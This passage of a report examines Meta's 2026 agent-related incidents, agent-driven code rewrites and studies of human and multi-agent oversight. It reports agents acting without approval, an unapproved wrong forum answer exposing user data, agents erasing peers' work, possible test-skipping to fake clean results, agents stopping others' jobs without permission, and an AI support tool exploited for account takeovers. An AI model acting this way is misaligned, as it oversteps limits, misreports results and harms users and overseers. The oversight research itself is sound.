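The gap between 220% and 36% also needs some care to interpret, because the 220% figure covers only internal platforms and infrastructure, where much of the work never appears as a feature. If an engineer makes Meta's servers cheaper to run, for example, users see no new feature.

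### Warnings before the layoffs

TechSpot reported that infrastructure teams raised concerns about the growth in AI-generated code as early as March, when one employee wrote of "reliability warning signs". In April another employee warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

The details of those actions aren't public. In a hypothetical case, an engineer removing an outdated setting might change it in one service, wait a day, and ask the owners of the other services before going on. An agent with the same task and broad access could change 300 services within minutes, before anyone noticed the first failure. Meta could prevent this by limiting how many services an agent can change at once, or by making the agent wait for approval after the first few.

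Braue (2026) describes a security incident at Meta that also came to light in March. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an AI agent posted an answer without the employee's approval. The answer was wrong. When a second employee followed it, engineers gained access to a large amount of user data and company information that they were not authorized to see. Meta responded that engineers need to stay sceptical of advice from agents.

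The second employee might have stopped if they had been sceptical, but Meta had earlier chances to prevent the incident. Software could have held the answer back until someone approved it, and access controls could have required another person to confirm any change that exposed so much data.

The warnings and the forum incident came before Meta's layoffs and most of its transfers, which took place in May. The loss of staff therefore can't explain them, although reports of coming layoffs had unsettled employees since March. The warnings and the incident are the best evidence that agents caused some of the trouble by themselves.

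### The Instagram takeovers

In June, hackers used Meta's new AI customer support tool to get into high-profile Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. According to Gergely in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, the tool let people take over an account without proving they owned it.

The AI tool was dealing with customers, which is a different problem from agents making careless changes to code. No one has reported whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty part. A company can guard against such a failure with an ordinary rule in the account software that blocks any change to who controls an account until the owner has proved their identity, whatever the chatbot requests. People have to think of that rule and test it. At most software companies, they would be the engineer or product manager responsible for the tool and a security specialist.

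Gergely includes the takeovers in a "string of embarrassing outages" that he attributes to the layoffs and transfers. The team behind the tool may have lost the person who would have noticed the gap, but he doesn't identify anyone, so the link to the layoffs and transfers is only plausible.

### What the figures cannot separate

By June, Meta had changed too many things at once for any one of them to explain its yearly totals. Agents were writing much more code, and the company had just laid off a tenth of its staff, including many managers. Infrastructure and product teams had lost a further 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work, according to Gergely, and some teams that had shrunk by 30–40% struggled to cope.

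Suppose an infrastructure team of 12 loses four people to transfers, including the engineer who designed its storage system. A month later, an agent makes a faulty change to that system. The designer might have rejected the change, or repaired the damage in two hours. The remaining engineers approve it after a hurried review and then need six hours to fix it. Meta's totals go up by one incident and six hours, but they don't show how much of this was due to the agent, the transfers or the review.

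The reduction in management is the hardest of these changes to connect with the incidents. Applied AI had the highest reported number of employees per manager, but much of its work was producing training data, such as puzzles, and managing that work badly wouldn't take Facebook offline. The division probably did more harm to reliability by taking experienced engineers from the teams that kept Meta's systems running. In other divisions, managers with too many direct reports may have failed to notice that code reviews were becoming hasty, but no published figures show whether that happened.

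Meta probably already has records that would show, for each major incident, whether an agent wrote the faulty change, whether a person read it before release, how many engineers the team had lost and how many direct reports its manager had. If incidents rose as much in teams that kept all their engineers as in teams that shrank in May, the agents would be the more likely cause. If they rose mainly in the teams that shrank, the reorganization would be the more likely cause.

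### One engineer and 64 agents

In the same month as Meta's layoffs, one programmer ran about 64 agents at once and finished in 11 days a project he thought would have taken three engineers a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail.

Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must manage much of the freeing of memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust catches many of these mistakes before a program runs, so Sumner wanted to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

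Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate the patterns in the old code. Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Agents then worked out how each part of Bun used memory, and Sumner read over the results himself. He tested the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

One agent translated each file and two others reviewed the translation. The reviewers saw only the code, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found that the new code would free the same memory twice, although it looked plausible and had passed Rust's own checks.

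Within about two minutes of the first full run, some of the agents, which were all sharing one copy of the code, ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against those commands, then split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy. He handled other problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting their code by hand.

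At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished translation added about a million lines. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read it. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching the differences they were supposed to.

The fan-out formula assumes that one person checks each agent in turn. With 10-minute checks, 64 agents would each have to run unattended for ten and a half hours between checks. Sumner avoided this limit by watching four groups instead of 64 separate agents, and by leaving most of the detailed checking to other agents and to Bun's existing tests.

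Those tests, about 60,000 of them, made more than a million separate checks. They didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could also run them on the Rust version. He accepted the translation only after every test passed on all six platforms he was testing. He also made sure the tests had actually run, because an agent could otherwise get a clean result by skipping the ones that failed.

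The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic began using the new version in Claude Code, its coding agent, in June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found evidence of it in his copy a month later.

By July, Bun's developers had found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. One came from a number that an agent had put in the code and marked as a placeholder. It reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the new limit. Two reviewing agents and a million checks had missed it. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

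Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so he had an interest in making the project look good, though he did publish its mistakes. He had also written the original program and knew how it was supposed to behave, an advantage that many of Meta's teams had just lost.

### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub's project took longer and replaced a program, the Copilot runtime, while people were using it. The runtime runs the agents in GitHub's coding assistant. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, led its translation from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), he presents the project as a rewrite that would have been too expensive before AI agents.

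The work took about 14.5 weeks. The AI use cost around $120,000, and Toub spent three weeks on the work, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Toub estimated that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two.

GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use the runtime. The team also kept adding features to the runtime during the project, according to Toub, whom Downie (2026) quotes in *Making the migration affordable*.

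Toub replaced one component at a time, through 128 sets of changes, and GitHub put out 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated tests and human review among the methods. Working in small steps made mistakes easier to trace, because if a release failed, the cause was probably in one of the few components changed since the previous release. Sumner's agents, by contrast, wrote the first version of the whole translation before any of it worked.

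Even split into 128 sets of changes, there was too much code for people to read. Each set averaged about 6,250 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than 12 hours to read a set and 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, to read them all. Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines, so GitHub, like Sumner, must have relied heavily on automated checks.

### Why these projects were cheap to check

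Toub and Sumner each had a working program to copy. An engineer who doubts the new version can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, without deciding what the right result is. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification.

The strictest example of the method is a smaller project from early 2026. A developer whom Willison quotes used agents to translate part of a JavaScript engine into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. From the start, the developer required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developer also chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

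New features are harder to check. If Meta asks an agent to make Instagram's search page more useful, reviewers have no finished page to compare with the result. Automated tests can confirm that the page loads and the buttons work, but someone still has to judge whether people will like it. An agent might write ten versions in an afternoon, but choosing between them could take a week of user trials. This could explain part of the gap in Meta's figures, since even a company whose agents made no mistakes might produce far more code but only somewhat more features.

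Engineer's Codex warns that agents working from an old system miss its hidden behaviour, some of which may never have been written down or tested. Unwritten practices can also be lost when software replaces people. For example, a support worker may refuse an odd request about an account even though no rule requires it, and a company that builds an AI tool from the written rules alone loses that protection.

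The successful rewrites are also a selected sample. Microsoft and Anthropic sell coding agents, and neither has much reason to publish an article about a rewrite that failed. The projects show that one person can supervise a great deal of agent work when the tests are good and the person knows the program well, but not how often such projects succeed.

### Longer runs and more code to review

At OpenAI, coding agents regularly work on a single task for more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep. During a run, an agent studies data on how an app is behaving, changes the code, restarts the app and tests it again. The engineers first tried to control the agents with one very long file of instructions, but it left the agents less room for the task and the code, so they missed important constraints. A short guide to where they could find information worked better.

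Runs this long let one person supervise more agents only if the results don't take proportionately longer to check.

Anthropic and the software company Linear have experimented with long runs in which agents fix bugs and clean up old code by themselves. Gergely thinks this works better than almost anyone expected until recently, but people still have to review the code before the companies can use it. He also mentions a company with 70 engineers that assigns one engineer to each project and is pleased with the results. Unless those engineers review one another's projects, the person who directs the agents is also the only one who checks their work.

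A company that worries about faulty code could require a senior engineer to approve every change that an agent writes. The time this takes depends on how much code the agents produce. Suppose a team of ten makes 50 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review. If everyone shares the reviewing equally, each person spends two and a half hours a week on it. An increase of 220%, as on Meta's internal platforms, would bring the team to 160 changes and 80 hours of reviewing a week. If only the two most senior engineers could approve changes, reviewing would fill a 40-hour week for each of them.

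They would probably start skimming well before that point. The work is also more tiring than the number of hours suggests, since most developers in the *From Delegation to Action Approval* survey found it very or extremely demanding to review code they had not written. After six hours of reviewing, an engineer may miss an error that would have been obvious in the morning.

The rule would be more practical if it covered only risky changes, such as those involving payments or personal data. If a tenth of all changes were risky, the two senior engineers would each spend four hours a week on them. But the team would need a reliable way to recognize risky changes. Meta's forum incident began with an answer to a technical question, which could easily have looked harmless.

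### Who was responsible for the checks

The table lists the checks that failed at Meta and those that worked in the rewrites, with the people or software that would normally do them.

| Case | What failed or worked | Who or what would normally do it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer on Meta's forum | No one approved the answer, and an engineer followed it | Software that enforces approval, and the engineer who used the answer |
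| Disruptive actions by Meta's agents | Agents acted without enough oversight | The engineers running the agents, and limits on the agents' access |
| Instagram takeovers | The support tool did not make people prove that an account was theirs | The tool's owner, a security reviewer and automated tests |
| Bun | Tests and reviewers found most errors before release | Automated tests, reviewing agents and the engineer in charge |
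| GitHub's Copilot runtime | The team tested and reviewed one component at a time | Automated tests, colleagues and the engineer in charge |

A line manager with the right technical knowledge could do some of this work, but none of it depends on having direct reports. Adding managers to Applied AI would not have made Instagram's support tool require proof of ownership.

Managers have more effect on whether anyone has the time and knowledge to do the checks. Toub had colleagues to review his work. At Meta, executives moved engineers with critical knowledge to training work two months after infrastructure teams began warning about reliability. A manager who knew those teams well could have explained which engineers the company needed to keep where they were, but one with 50 direct reports might not know.

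But a well-informed manager would also have needed some influence over the transfers. Meta moved the engineers despite written concerns from the infrastructure teams.

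## Experiments on checking AI work and on assigning responsibility

Meta's incident totals rose while the company was changing its staff, teams and tools at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time. They can also plant an error in an agent's work, so they know what a careful reviewer should find.

### Reviewing an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, it made a mistake that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, its code broke a requirement but still passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

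Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not reveal the fault. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the total should have been zero.

Most people who missed a fault had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own work. In another five, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained.

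Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes went into the repair rather than checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference to how many faults people fixed.

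An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the pattern holds, a more reliable agent could be harder to oversee, because engineers would see fewer of the obvious failures that prompt them to look closely.

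Feedback may help more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of the rise, but a company can give similar feedback by telling engineers which errors they missed.

#### Reviewing tests that an AI wrote

Sumner could trust Bun's tests because they existed before the agents started. A team building something new may also ask an AI to write the tests, and then someone has to judge them.

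*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. One function lists the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion kept the repeats, so it would have rejected a correct answer.

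Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident about both. Explanations in plain English did not improve their accuracy overall, and they were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones.

Both experiments used small, unfamiliar pieces of code with nothing at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying heavily on such artificial tasks. An engineer at Meta usually knows the product and will be blamed for an outage, which should encourage care. But real changes are much longer and arrive all day.

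#### Supervising several agents at once

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for people who run several coding agents at once. The tool helps them divide up the work, keeps a log of each agent and shows on a dashboard which one needs attention. Sixteen developers worked through matched sets of six small programming jobs with and without it.

With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 jobs, compared with 4.2 without it. The largest number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.3 to 3.3 on average. That is close to the four agents in the earlier fan-out example, though they had little reason to run more with only six short jobs to do.

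The developers found it easier to keep track of the agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to correct an agent that had gone wrong. Long and colleagues measured finished jobs and the developers' impressions, not how many faults got through. A dashboard can therefore let each engineer run more agents without showing whether the engineer is checking them properly.

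### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag, as the programmers did when they relied on a passed check. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the Meta employee did when acting on an agent's answer in the company forum.

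Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

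*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. The AI also led them to correct 29 mistakes. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct judgments more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

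The two results are closer than they look, because the 7% counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right. Averaged over all 40 mammograms, the radiologists' losses are about 11% for the very experienced and 18% for the inexperienced. The experts with the tissue samples also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from its errors.

#### What reduced it

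*Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. For code, a reviewer could write down what a change must do before opening it. Someone who had noted that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out would probably have caught the billing fault. The AI's explanations help when they make its answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.

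*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right number whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong corrected fewer errors than those who did not. A company gives engineers the same incentive to let errors through if they can approve an agent's change with one click but have to write a long explanation to reject it.

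Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, which is a reason to doubt that Meta could fix poor reviewing just by including review quality in performance ratings. However, a small payment for an online task is a much weaker incentive than the prospect of a promotion. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but Beck and colleagues measured this scepticism without trying to change it, so the result does not show that Meta's advice to stay sceptical would work.

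Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour AI course. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those given a version without them.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

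Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

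Reviewers with the accuracy rates that Kaufman and Murali reported can make an AI's work worse. If an AI wrote 1,000 assertions, 900 of them correct, these reviewers would catch 49 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject 234 correct ones. If they fixed every wrong assertion they caught and spoiled every correct one they rejected, the number of correct assertions would fall from 900 to 715. The real loss would be smaller because programmers can run an assertion before they delete it.

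These averages don't justify ending human review. They count all errors equally, but a company may accept slower routine work if a reviewer stops one serious leak of user data. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation, but it fits how Sumner divided the checking with his agents.

### Teams of AI agents

If other agents do the checking, each agent may treat the safety of the whole product as another agent's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

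In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, so they had to decide which to favour. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated nobody without sepsis, the average cost would have been $1,445 per patient.

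In the standard team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

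#### How Srinivasan and colleagues measured responsibility

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. For example, a coder who writes only the part that reads patient records may never run the finished program and see that it sends sick patients home. Psychologists have studied this effect in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s.

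Another AI model read the records of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. It also noted when an agent said the repair was someone else's job or argued that it was unnecessary. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation.

The standard teams tested less often than single agents did. On average, an agent noticed the harm in 27% of the teams' runs. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to four points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of it. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between teams and single agents.

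In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract views without containing misinformation, which was often more popular. Teams again did worse on safety, but testing, noticing and fixing explained only about 16% of the difference, and that share was not statistically significant.

#### Which changes helped

The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the standard team's safety score, averaged over the five models. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

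| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The group chat greatly helped some models on the sepsis task but did not help others. Mythos Preview's score rose by 54 points, while Opus 4.6's fell slightly. Coders could use the chat to ask about one another's parts, but adding it did not make any of them responsible for testing the whole.

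Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents review one another's work, using assigned reviewers, fellow coders or the project manager. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole program's safety. The reason is uncertain, but each review began with one coder's part, so reviewers may have approved that part and assumed someone else would catch a problem in the rest.

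The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal, and it could change any other coder's work. On the sepsis task, the lead helped mostly by getting the program tested and repaired. Telling all eight coders they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably.

The document worked differently from the lead. The project manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and every coder received a copy. The agents then seem to have made more cautious choices in their own parts, though they did not test or notice problems more often. Those choices could explain why the document added to the lead's effect.

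Naming a lead did little by itself on the news task, so it doesn't help much on every task. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients and spending more. The lead and the document mostly changed which goal the team favoured, and a company that cared mainly about cost might not consider that an improvement.

Teams of agents writing consulting proposals gave a similar result, at least for the oldest model, Opus 4.1. The ten requests ranged from cutting a hospital's costs to evading sanctions, and an AI judge scored the ethics of each proposal. Some teams were flat and others had a partner directing four managers. An ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the score above that of a single agent, and adding a safety document raised it further. The gaps were smaller for most of the newer models.

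### When each person has a separate agent

The agents in those teams shared the same goals, but in a company, two engineers may have separate agents that compete for the same computers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such conflicts in 77 scenarios, comparing one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight that was too small for all of them. With Anthropic's Opus 5 model, a single coordinating agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Many never acted. With another model, Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

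Some models had the opposite fault. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. The group usually got more valuable work done in those runs, but users whose jobs were stopped would be unlikely to consider that good coordination.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and teams of every size did better. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

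A lead was not always necessary. In another setting, four agents had to get repairs into a shared program before a deadline, with too little capacity to test all the repairs. Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. In a simulated clinic, agents booking urgent appointments often offered patients a later date or sent them elsewhere. Once their instructions ruled this out and told them to act on everything they heard, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single coordinator's 84%.

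### How far this applies to Meta

The agent experiments support naming someone who is responsible for the whole product and can change any part of it. This might help with products like Meta's Instagram support tool. One engineer could build a chatbot that follows requests correctly, and another could build a working function for changing an account's email address, but nobody might check whether a stranger can use the two together to take over an account. A named owner would have a reason to check this. Meta has not said whether the tool had such an owner.

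That owner could be an individual contributor. The safety lead in the sepsis task was a coder with authority over the code but not over its colleagues' careers. Because the experiments used software, which has no career, they cannot show whether Meta's pod leads should have had a say in performance ratings.

The standard sepsis team already had a manager, whose eight direct reports were close to the usual benchmark of seven for people. It still did much worse than a single agent with the more capable models. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to that manager did not reliably help, perhaps because coders who never ran the whole program had few concerns to report. If the comparison with people holds, a company could add managers to every team and still have nobody testing the complete product.

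But the comparison is loose. An agent follows its instructions within seconds and has no other duties, whereas an engineer named as safety lead may also have a deadline, and a manager who cares more about that deadline than about the safety work. A human manager can notice that conflict and give the engineer time for the safety work. The agents' project manager never had to do this, coach a new hire or persuade anyone to stay, and these tasks would be much of a manager's job in Applied AI.

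These experiments also don't suggest how many people such a manager should have. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the sepsis team at eight coders throughout. Paliskara and colleagues varied the team size and found that their AI leads were less effective with 16 agents than with eight. But the limit there was how well one AI model could rank jobs and direct other agents through messages, so the result is little help in judging whether a person can manage 20 engineers or 50.
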